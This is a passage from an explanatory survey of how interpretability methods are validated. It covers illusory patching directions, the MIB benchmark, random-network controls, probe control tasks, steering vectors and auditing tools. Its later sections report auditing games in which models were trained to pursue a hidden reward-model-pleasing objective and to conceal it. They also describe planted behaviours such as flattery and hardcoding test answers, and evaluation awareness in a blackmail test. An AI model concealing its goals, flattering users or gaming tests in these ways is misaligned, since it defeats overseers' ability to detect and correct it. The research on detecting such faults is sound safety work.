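Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that stores which of the two names comes first. They looked inside the layer-8 perceptron, which Wang and colleagues had found unimportant for the task, and in the residual stream just after that layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference. A reduction above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name, as intended.

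| What they patched | Layer-8 perceptron | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that the relevant later weights ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

The direction in the residual stream passes both checks, so the search method can find a genuine representation. In the perceptron, most of the effect came from a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. The layer turns 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues expect dormant paths of this kind to be common, and think they could explain why one method for editing facts in a language model works even in layers that don't seem to store the facts.

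Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that these are facts about the network's geometry, not illusions. They also show that the check in the table's second row can reject a good direction. Everyone agrees that the third neuron of the tiny network carries x. But if we remove the part of its direction that the output weights ignore, we are left with (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching from 5 into 1 along this gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. By that check, the third neuron would count as an illusion too.

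Wu and colleagues also think that the search in the perceptron failed. The patch made the model switch names in only 4.2% of cases, whereas they had seen success rates of around 85% in other work. A large fall in the logit difference need not change any answers. If the probability of the right name drops from 50.5% to 50.25%, the difference has halved, but the model still gives the same name. Wu and colleagues judge an explanation by whether interventions based on it control the model's behaviour, and this patch gave very little control. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argue that several parts of a circuit usually share the work, so three parts that each lower the difference by half its original value would together reliably change the answer.

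The objection about the third neuron is good, so the second row of the table can't establish an illusion. The third row is harder to dismiss, because replacing everything inside the perceptron moved the model slightly in the wrong direction, so the layer's ordinary output doesn't seem to carry the signal. The layer might contain two signals that cancel out, in which case a patch along one direction would reveal one of them. Makelov and colleagues think it unlikely that so many layers contain such pairs, while Wu and colleagues would find a confirmed case interesting.

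We can't settle this with the tiny network because, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge, rotating its hidden layer would swap the roles of the faithful and the illusory direction. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the perceptron's activations with the residual stream's, which is a much less natural way to divide up the model. A dormant path may work as well as any other for someone who only wants to change the model's answers, but it doesn't explain how the model answers when nobody intervenes.

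Wu and colleagues also looked for the name-order signal in the attention heads of layer 8. The two heads that mattered most were the ones Wang and colleagues had identified. But patching a direction across both switched the name in less than 20% of cases, compared with about 70% for the residual stream. The signal seems to be spread over more heads than the circuit suggests.

### A common benchmark

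If every research group chooses its own intervention, nobody can tell whether a new method for finding circuits is better than an old one. *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), fixes many of these choices. For each test input, it specifies which other input supplies the replacement activations. It covers four public language models and four tasks: indirect-object identification, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. Part of the test data is hidden, and for the indirect-object task the hidden part includes names that aren't in the public data.

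The benchmark defines the faithfulness of a circuit C as

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)],

where m measures the preference for one answer over another, N is the full network, and ∅ is the network with every part replaced. Subtracting m(∅) prevents a circuit from getting credit for what the network would do with no working parts. Mueller and colleagues compute f for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections upwards, and plot it against size. They then take two scores from the curve. One is the area under it, which is large when a method finds parts that help with the task. The other is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, which is zero when circuits of every size behave just like the full network.

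These scores can disagree. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) describes a circuit for garden-path sentences, which lead readers towards a wrong interpretation partway through. The circuit's faithfulness was 3.48, probably because it left out many parts that counteract the ones it included. Such a circuit raises the first score and worsens the second. This trade-off may be acceptable to someone looking for parts that help produce the behaviour, but not to someone who wants to explain the whole behaviour.

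On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, the average distance from the full network (the second score) was 0.75 for random circuits. The slow, exact method of patching each connection in turn reduced it to 0.02, and a fast approximation reduced it to 0.03. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit, to check whether each method picked the right connections. On this test, the fast approximation scored 0.81 (1 is perfect), while the exact method scored 0.28, worse than random selection at 0.44. They suggest they may have run the exact method on too few examples because it is so slow. They also note that it measures each connection separately, so it can miss effects that appear only when several change together. The comparison between the two tests is rough because they use different models, but closely matching a network's behaviour evidently doesn't guarantee that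 a method has found the right connections.

Using the same replacement inputs in every test makes scores comparable, but those inputs may still be the wrong ones. Mueller and colleagues accept that the choice of inputs largely defines the task. For example, if the replacement sentence swaps a name for a random one, the circuit has to explain only why the model prefers the right name to a random name.

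Later in 2025, researchers entered new methods in an open competition based on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes two ideas that worked well for finding circuits. The first was to average several methods' scores for each connection. For GPT-2 on the indirect-object task, this raised the area under the curve from 1.85, the result of the fast approximation the entrants had started from, to 2.43. The second was to discard connections whose estimated effect switched between helpful and harmful across data samples. This reduced the distance from the full network in several cases, but for one model on the multiple-choice questions the distance was 0.45, much worse than the 0.14 of an existing method.

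The benchmark also tests methods for locating an algorithm's variables in a network, such as the carried 1 in addition. Mueller and colleagues found that distributed alignment search did best, and that sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons. Arad and colleagues report significant gains from a team that used non-linear mappings. But Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough mapping can fit almost any algorithm to a network, so those gains are convincing only to the extent that they hold on inputs quite unlike the ones used to train the mapping.

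## Comparing the explanation with controls and simpler methods

Sutter and colleagues' non-linear mappings scored well even on networks with random weights, so a high score on a trained network may mean very little. To interpret a score, researchers can run the same analysis on a system with nothing to find, run it on a system whose workings they already know, or check whether a simpler method performs as well.

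### Systems with nothing to find

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to track the photographs. The analysis had tested thousands of places separately, and a few passed by chance. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 1,000 tests on noise will produce about 50. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with a copy of BERT whose weights are random. Some of the model's activations still correlated with whether a film review was positive or negative.

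Correcting for the number of tests removes false alarms of this kind, but it doesn't help when an analysis reliably produces convincing results regardless of what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this problem in two ways. They replaced an image network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the saliency maps before and after. They also trained a network on images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change a lot in both tests.

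The simplest map, the gradient, scores each pixel by how much a small change to it would change the output. It passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced maps that hardly changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a neural network. When the gradient was multiplied by the input, people could still make out the bird in the maps after several layers had become random, but the correlation between the old and new maps, counting positive and negative scores separately, had already fallen to zero. Judging these maps by eye is a mistake because multiplying by the input puts the picture back into them.

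*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results depend on the images. If a picture contains a single bird, a map has little else to highlight. The paper modified the tests to use images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the right object, and its maps for the trained network looked different from those for a random network. A failed control is therefore a good reason to distrust a method on similar inputs, but it doesn't prove that the method ignores the network on all inputs.

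### Control tasks for probes

Researchers train probes, so a probe may learn a task that the network itself never learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with ELMo, an early language model. Their probes read a word's activations and assigned it one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. They defined

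selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 neurons can memorise almost anything, so its accuracy is the weakest evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be slightly more accurate on the first layer because it makes it easier to tell which word is present.

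The control task has its own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always gets the same label in the control task. The best way to solve the control task is therefore to memorise a list, which makes it unlike any real question about language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74% on a control task, making it the least selective in the comparison, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations contain nothing that could help predict random labels. Activations do contain the word's identity, which is all the control task requires. Low selectivity may therefore mean that words are easy to tell apart in the activations, not that the activations lack grammatical information.

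It helps to design a control that tests a specific alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when researchers patch them into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the controls shuffles the labels only among activations from the same position, which preserves the link between position and success. All 50 main probes beat this control, so position alone can't explain their success. The average margin was 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

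### Sparse autoencoders and random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder, and scored each description by how well it predicted which words activated the feature. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. The researchers also ran the trained model with its word embeddings replaced by random numbers, which were redrawn every time a word appeared. Features from that version scored close to chance.

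The descriptions succeed on random networks because the input still has structure. In one of these networks, a feature was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Such a feature's activity is easy to predict, but the network didn't learn it. Some simple algebra suggests how the input's structure can survive random weights. Suppose a layer's input is x = Dz, where z is a list of feature strengths, mostly zero, and the columns of D are the features' directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which is the same list z with new directions. An autoencoder could recover z even though the layer has done nothing useful with it. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs sparser, but left open which effect matters more.

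Trained and random networks did differ in some ways. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in the random models they still responded to only one word or a few. Only the trained model had features that responded to many different words and were still easy to describe. The scores also separated trained from random networks better when the models were small. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score can't rule out that the features of trained models are empty, not that they are empty.

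*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model unchanged and restricted the autoencoder. In the mildest version, every feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. Descriptions of these features were about as accurate as descriptions of an ordinary autoencoder's features (0.88 against 0.90), and the features were just as good for editing one fact without changing others (0.73 against 0.72). The researchers conclude that passing current tests isn't enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

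This restriction still allows a lot of learning. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to a random direction r can be written as 0.8r + 0.6u, where u is a perpendicular direction that training is free to choose. Korznikov and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 activations at each position. Two random directions in a space that large typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction is far more than chance would produce. When they froze the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and the share of the variance that one type of autoencoder reconstructed fell from 0.85 to 0.58, so these tests can evidently detect some learning.

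The test of whether a single feature can pick out a concept, such as a text's language or topic, was worse at distinguishing learned features from random ones. An ordinary autoencoder scored 0.70, where guessing scores 0.50. An autoencoder that could not learn what its features respond to, apart from a threshold, scored 0.65, which is three quarters of the ordinary autoencoder's improvement over guessing. With tens of thousands of random features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance.

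### What random networks inherit from their input

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes making the comparison with random networks into a statistical test. Researchers repeat the whole analysis on B randomised networks and count the number k that score at least as well as the trained one. Then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper applies the test to three kinds of probe, using 100 random networks for each.

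- For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT easily beat guessing, but none could be distinguished from probes on random networks.
- For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers did better than random networks.
- For the latitude and longitude of places, the embeddings in a small Pythia model explained about 45% of the variance before any layer had processed them. Random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than random ones, and by the final layers the difference was clear.

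Most of BERT's layers still contain information about grammar, because much of it is already in the words and survives a pass through random layers. The comparison measures what the trained layers add, so it can test the claim that a network's layers build a map of the world, but not the claim that their activations contain one. The result also depends on what is randomised. The Pythia test kept the trained embeddings, so the 45% is still a product of training, though not of training the layers.

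### Systems whose workings are known

Testing a method on random networks can reveal false findings, but not whether the method can find real structure. Jonas and Kording therefore tried standard neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I (*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, 2017). Engineers understand this chip completely, and a simulator gives the state of each of its 3,510 transistors at every moment. The chip's "behaviours" in the study were starting up three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

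Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. Removing any one of the other 385 affected only some of the games, and a researcher could have labelled a few of these "Donkey Kong transistors". That label would be false, even though the measurements are correct, because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two bits, and are not specialised for any game. Someone who ablates a network's attention heads and names each one after the task that fails could make the same mistake.

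Other methods did little better. The activity of some transistors tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although they weren't directly involved in setting it. A statistical analysis of which regions influence which correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, but in one game it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. A method for summarising the activity of all the transistors detected the chip's clock and its memory read/write signal. None of these results came close to an engineering student's understanding that the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out.

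Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a brain is not a processor. They also think removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation. Interpretability researchers can create similar conditions, which is a good reason to study narrow tasks such as completing a sentence with the right name.

Researchers can also build neural networks with known workings, such as Miller and colleagues' small transformer. Its weights came from Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues released in 2023. Compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones, so a method could succeed on them and fail on an ordinary network. In 2024, Rohan Gupta and colleagues instead trained transformers to contain a chosen circuit, which makes the weights more realistic. In Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, one method matched GPT-2's behaviour almost perfectly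 but performed poorly on a model of this kind.

Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations to test whether sparse autoencoders recover known features. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added together about 20 at a time. When all the features were equally common, one type of autoencoder reconstructed 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. Another type, which used exactly 20 features for each input, recovered 99.9% of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four types reconstructed 71% of the variance. The best recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, mostly the most common ones.

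Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. But in an easier test, with 512 features in 256 dimensions, Heap and colleagues found that autoencoders recovered nearly all of them if the penalty for using many features was neither too large nor too small. The true features of a real language model are unknown, so nobody can check whether the settings are good. Real features also tend to occur together, which may make them harder to recover than the independent features Korznikov and colleagues created.

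### Cheaper methods for the same job

An explanation can pass such controls and still be less useful than something simpler. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods at detecting a concept in a text and at steering a model to write about it. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models, using existing descriptions of autoencoder features. The detection test included difficult cases in which a related word had a different meaning. For steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and read as fluent text (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean,

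3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

which is zero if any of the three is zero. A fluent answer that ignored the concept therefore got no credit.

Prompting the model to include the concept worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. For detection, one of the best methods was difference in means, which finds a direction by taking the average activations for texts with the concept and subtracting the average for texts without it. This took 144 examples per concept. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive on either task, even though the concepts came from descriptions of their features.

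Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly blame those descriptions. They relabelled the features by matching them with the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They kept up to 50 of the best matches whose features also seemed to influence the output, and chose a steering strength for each. Steering then worked almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, though still not as well as prompting. So bad labels probably explain some of the earlier result. But Jørgensen and Hansen selected concepts for which they had found a good feature, while AxBench fixed the concepts in advance. Their method also needs labelled data, and one attraction of sparse autoencoders was that they can be trained without it.

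In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders in conditions chosen to favor them. They trained probes on 113 datasets under difficult conditions: few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. A probe that can use only a few meaningful features from a sparse autoencoder should be more reliable in these conditions. Such probes did beat ordinary ones on some datasets, but any method will do that if enough datasets are tested. The researchers therefore asked whether adding the new probes to a set of ordinary ones would improve results, and they found no consistent improvement.

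Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind found much the same in 2025 when they trained probes to detect harmful requests. An ordinary linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of request. Probes that used a few autoencoder features could fit the training data but did worse on the unfamiliar requests, where the researchers had hoped they would do better. (The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.)

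### Whether losing to a baseline makes an explanation false

Orgad and colleagues count beating prompting and fine-tuning as a sign of success, which is a sensible standard for a tool but a poor test of whether an explanation is true. A prompt isn't a rival account of how the network works, and it may change the output by activating the feature in question. As Jørgensen and Hansen point out, developers also train these models to follow instructions, which gives prompting a large advantage. So the description of a feature may be accurate even if the feature steers the model worse than a prompt does.

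Losing at detection is more serious. If a feature is supposed to be the network's representation of harmful intent, but a probe on the same activations detects harmful intent much better, the activations contain relevant information that the feature leaves out. The feature may be only part of the representation, or its name may be too broad. The network may also separate harmful requests from harmless ones differently from the people who labelled the data, in which case the feature would match the network better than the probe does, despite matching the labels less well. Researchers could check this by changing the feature on the disputed requests and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes.

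An explanation that scores no better than a random control may still be true, but its score is not evidence for it. If a feature's description would have scored 0.9 whether or not the network had learned anything, the score gives us no reason to believe that the network had.

Defenders of sparse autoencoders can also fairly reply that these comparisons test them on the wrong task. Probes and prompts require someone to know which concept to look for, whereas an autoencoder might reveal one that nobody had thought of. But autoencoders should be compared with simpler methods at discovery too. Kantamneni and colleagues at first thought autoencoders were good at exposing spurious correlations and bad labels in datasets, then got similar results with simpler methods. If an autoencoder leads the bank's engineer to suspect that the network relies on postcodes, the engineer should ask whether a table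 of refusals by postcode would have raised the same suspicion.

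## Checking that the explanation predicts behaviour it was not built on

Suppose the engineer concludes, from the table or the autoencoder, that the network refuses people from certain postcodes. This explanation only describes decisions the network has already made. It deserves more trust if it has predictive validity, meaning it improves forecasts about cases the engineer hadn't seen. Those cases could be next month's applications, a different task such as mortgages, or a retrained version of the network. An explanation that works for new applications may fail for the retrained network, so anyone who claims predictive validity should say which kind of case they mean.

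### Measuring how much an explanation helps

Barez and colleagues propose two measures of an explanation's value to the people who use it:

explanation utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)
debugging utility = P(error fixed with the explanation) − P(error fixed without it).

Suppose one group of loan officers predicts the network's decisions on 400 unseen applications and gets 280 right. Another group reads the engineer's explanation first and gets 328 right. The explanation utility is 0.82 − 0.70, or 0.12. If we treat the predictions as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.18. With the same accuracies but only 50 predictions per group, it would run from −0.05 to 0.29, so the study couldn't show that the explanation helped. The bank then asks two teams to repair the same 40 wrongful refusals. The team without the explanation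 fixes 12 and the team with it fixes 14, so the debugging utility is 0.05. People may be able to predict a refusal from a postcode without knowing which training records to remove.

How much an explanation improves people's predictions of a network depends heavily on the test cases. If the network approves 95% of applications, people who always predict approval are right 95% of the time, and no explanation can raise their accuracy by more than 5 percentage points. People can also predict an accurate network's outputs without an explanation, by working out the right answers themselves.

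In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal designed a study to avoid these problems. They balanced the cases a model got right against the cases it got wrong, and compared people's predictions before and after they had seen explanations. They never showed an explanation of the test input, because that could give away the model's output. Of five methods, only two clearly helped. LIME, which fits a simple model around one input, helped people predict decisions about data in tables. A method that compared an input with a similar training example helped them predict what would happen if the input changed. People's ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones helped.

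Yanda Chen and colleagues applied a similar test in 2023 to language models' explanations of their own answers. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. Such inferences were often wrong, and they were no more reliable when the explanation was more plausible. In 2026, however, Harry Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations of themselves do help observers predict the models' behaviour. Barez and colleagues warn that human studies are expensive and that the results depend on who reads the explanations, since an explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher may mean nothing to a loan officer.

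### Steering vectors and probes on changed inputs

Anyone who names a steering vector after a trait is making a forecast. Adding the "sycophancy" direction should make a model more sycophantic on other prompts too, not just on the ones used to find it. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested this with 40 datasets and two chat models. Each question x had an answer y₊ that showed the trait and an answer y₋ that didn't. The vector was the average difference between the activations for the two answers:

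v = average of [a(x, y₊) − a(x, y₋)].

They added λv to the activations, with λ between −1.5 and 1.5, and measured how far the logit of y₊ exceeded that of y₋. Steerability is the slope of a line fitted to these measurements. A negative slope means that the vector pushes the model away from the trait.

In several datasets, almost half the inputs had negative slopes, even though the examples used to build the vector came from the same dataset. An average can hide this. If 55% of inputs have a slope of 2 and 45% have a slope of −1, the average is 0.65, which looks like a modest success. Some of the variation depended on whether the trait answer was labelled A or B, or was "Yes" or "No", although the researchers had balanced these in the data. The vectors may therefore partly represent something other than the trait.

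Tan and colleagues then added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Vectors that had worked before usually still worked, but on average less well. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem because people mostly want to steer a model towards behaviour it doesn't normally show. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering tends to be less reliable when the individual activation differences point in different directions, and when the activations for the two kinds of answer overlap. Researchers can check for both before steering.

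Probes can also fail on kinds of statements they were not trained on. In 2023, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann retested probes that seemed to detect whether a language model took a statement to be true. Probes trained on ordinary statements generalised poorly to negated ones, so "tracks truth" was a bad description of what they had learned.

### Finding a fault that someone has planted

Nobody knows the true explanation of most faults, so nobody can say for certain whether an investigator has found it. An auditing game avoids this problem. One group trains a model to have a hidden fault, and another group, which doesn't know what it is, tries to find it.

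Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game in 2025. They first trained a language model on documents about an invented Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One was for recipes that include chocolate, and another was against advising people to see a doctor. Then they trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why. An investigator who reports that the model adds chocolate to recipes has explained one habit, but one who reports that it does whatever it has learned that reward models favour can also make predictions about the five preferences it wasn't trained to act on.

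Three of the four teams that played Marks and colleagues' game found the hidden objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). People can't play the game again once they know the answer, so researchers have since used AI agents as investigators. The agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* solved the game in 13% of attempts, or 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many runs. The same post reports that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning. The agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on data that included the invented documents, but failed with one trained on other data. The autoencoder may have helped largely by letting the agents search for incriminating text.

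Testing a tool on a single planted fault gives little evidence of how it will do on others. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, and used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could chat with each model and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

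With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used a second language model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text outside the chat format. On the models that were easiest to audit, tools that read or changed activations raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

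The chat-only agent detected a model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder raised this to 8, but two of the tools that generated varied prompts raised it to 15. In another case, the autoencoder showed features for competitive programming on a model that cheats by hardcoding the answers to tests. The agent asked general coding questions anyway and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap, since the agent had the evidence but didn't turn it into the right hypothesis. A better investigator might do more with the same tool.

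Planted faults may also be easier to find than faults acquired during ordinary training, because the narrow training used to plant them tends to leave traces in a model's activations that ordinary training might not.

### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool from Anthropic that turns an activation into a few short paragraphs. It consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of a word and writes a description z. The reconstructor reads only z and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation. Training reduces the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², and the researchers report

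variance explained = 1 − (average ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. Their autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective does not reward a description for being true, or even readable. If the verbaliser wrote "banana" whenever the activation represented Russian, and the reconstructor learned to decode it, the error would be just as low. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore began by training both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, and later penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point. Opus wrote these summaries by reading the text before each activation and imagining what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. The descriptions sound like a model's thoughts partly because Opus wrote the first examples that way.

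Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions in several ways:

- They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the two models were probably not relying on a hidden code.
- They compared the descriptions with the text the model had been reading. Many specific claims were false, and the rate didn't fall with training. Claims about general themes were more accurate than details, and so were claims that recurred at neighbouring words.
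- They edited a description of a planned rhyme, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", and turned both versions back into activations. Adding the difference to the model's activations changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.
- They looked for evaluation awareness that the model hadn't put into words. The descriptions mentioned it more often in tests than in real use, and tended to mention it less when the test prompts were more realistic.

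The last check is the closest to a forecast, because the researchers could say beforehand which way the measurement should move. However, it doesn't show how much awareness the model has. In a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the descriptions revealed less awareness than the model's own responses did, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 words from each long response. The check on false claims covers only claims about the text, which anyone can look up, and not claims about what the model plans or suspects.

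The researchers also gave a natural language autoencoder to agents playing Marks and colleagues' game. These agents could find the root cause without seeing any of the training data, whereas sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. But the researchers had read activations at a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. When they used a later layer, the descriptions mentioned some of the model's habits but not reward models. An auditor with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to use.

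### Faults that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether tools like these help to explain ordinary mistakes. They collected surprising responses from language models, mostly to real users' prompts. For example, a user asked Gemma, a model from Google, to explain a program that contained

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random() × max) + min.

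Gemma gave 2 to 9 as the range of values that randomNum(10, 2) returns, but the correct range is 2 to 11. One hypothesis was that the names "max" and "min" caused the mistake. When an agent renamed them "a" and "b", the number of responses with the mistake fell from 26 of 30 to 1 of 30.

A second agent then predicted the results of such experiments. It read the original conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and estimated the probability that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers used edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by no more than 15, so that the results were clear. Some agents could also query a tool that read Gemma's activations. One such tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

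The table shows the results for 1,294 proposed edits. Each score is the chance that the agent gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen edit that mattered than to a randomly chosen edit that didn't.

| What the agent could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With a natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
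| With a sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any agent's predictions overall, and two tools made Gemini's much worse. The tools changed many individual predictions for better or worse, so the agents weren't simply ignoring them. In one case, Gemma had to look up a Twitch channel that the user hadn't named, and it used "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated function. The autoencoder's descriptions were full of references to famous streamers, so the agent wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

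The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions included the link for only 3 of 479 edits that changed the behaviour. This may be why such tools do better in auditing games. A planted fault can show up as a concept that is absent from the prompt, which is suspicious in itself, whereas the cause of an ordinary mistake is usually in the prompt, where the agent can read it without a tool.

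According to *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, activation oracles often give answers too vague to be falsifiable, and they give confident but wrong answers when asked for details. Many of their apparent successes came from paraphrasing the text near the activation. A good control for this, used in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), is to give the oracle activations from the same words in different contexts and check whether its answers change.

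These tools might still be good for discovery, as defenders of sparse autoencoders argue. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues took four cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested a cause, and described only the behaviour to two older Claude models. For every case, each model named the cause within its first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The test slightly favoured the models, since people who knew the answers wrote the descriptions, but the results suggest that the hypotheses weren't hard to think of.

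Karvonen and colleagues discuss an important limitation of the experiment in a post about the work. Anyone who can edit the prompt can see what the edit does, so nobody needs a tool to predict it. People most need to read activations when no such experiment is available, and deliberate deception may have a clearer internal representation than a coding mistake. Karvonen and colleagues still think that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive evidence, and they point out that most uses of the tools in audits of released models lack a comparison with someone who reads only the transcript.

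In one experiment, models were trained to explain their own behaviour, and other models used the explanations to predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped weak predictors, but they were specific, confident and often wrong, so they misled strong ones. How useful an explanation is therefore depends on what its reader could have worked out without it.

### Predictive concept decoders

Researchers can train an explanation method directly to predict behaviour. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* describes one such method, Vincent Huang and colleagues' predictive concept decoders, which have two parts. An encoder reduces a model's activations to a short list of active concepts, and a decoder must predict the model's behaviour from that list alone. The researchers train both parts on the model's activations and outputs over large amounts of web text, then train the decoder to answer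 people's questions about the model.

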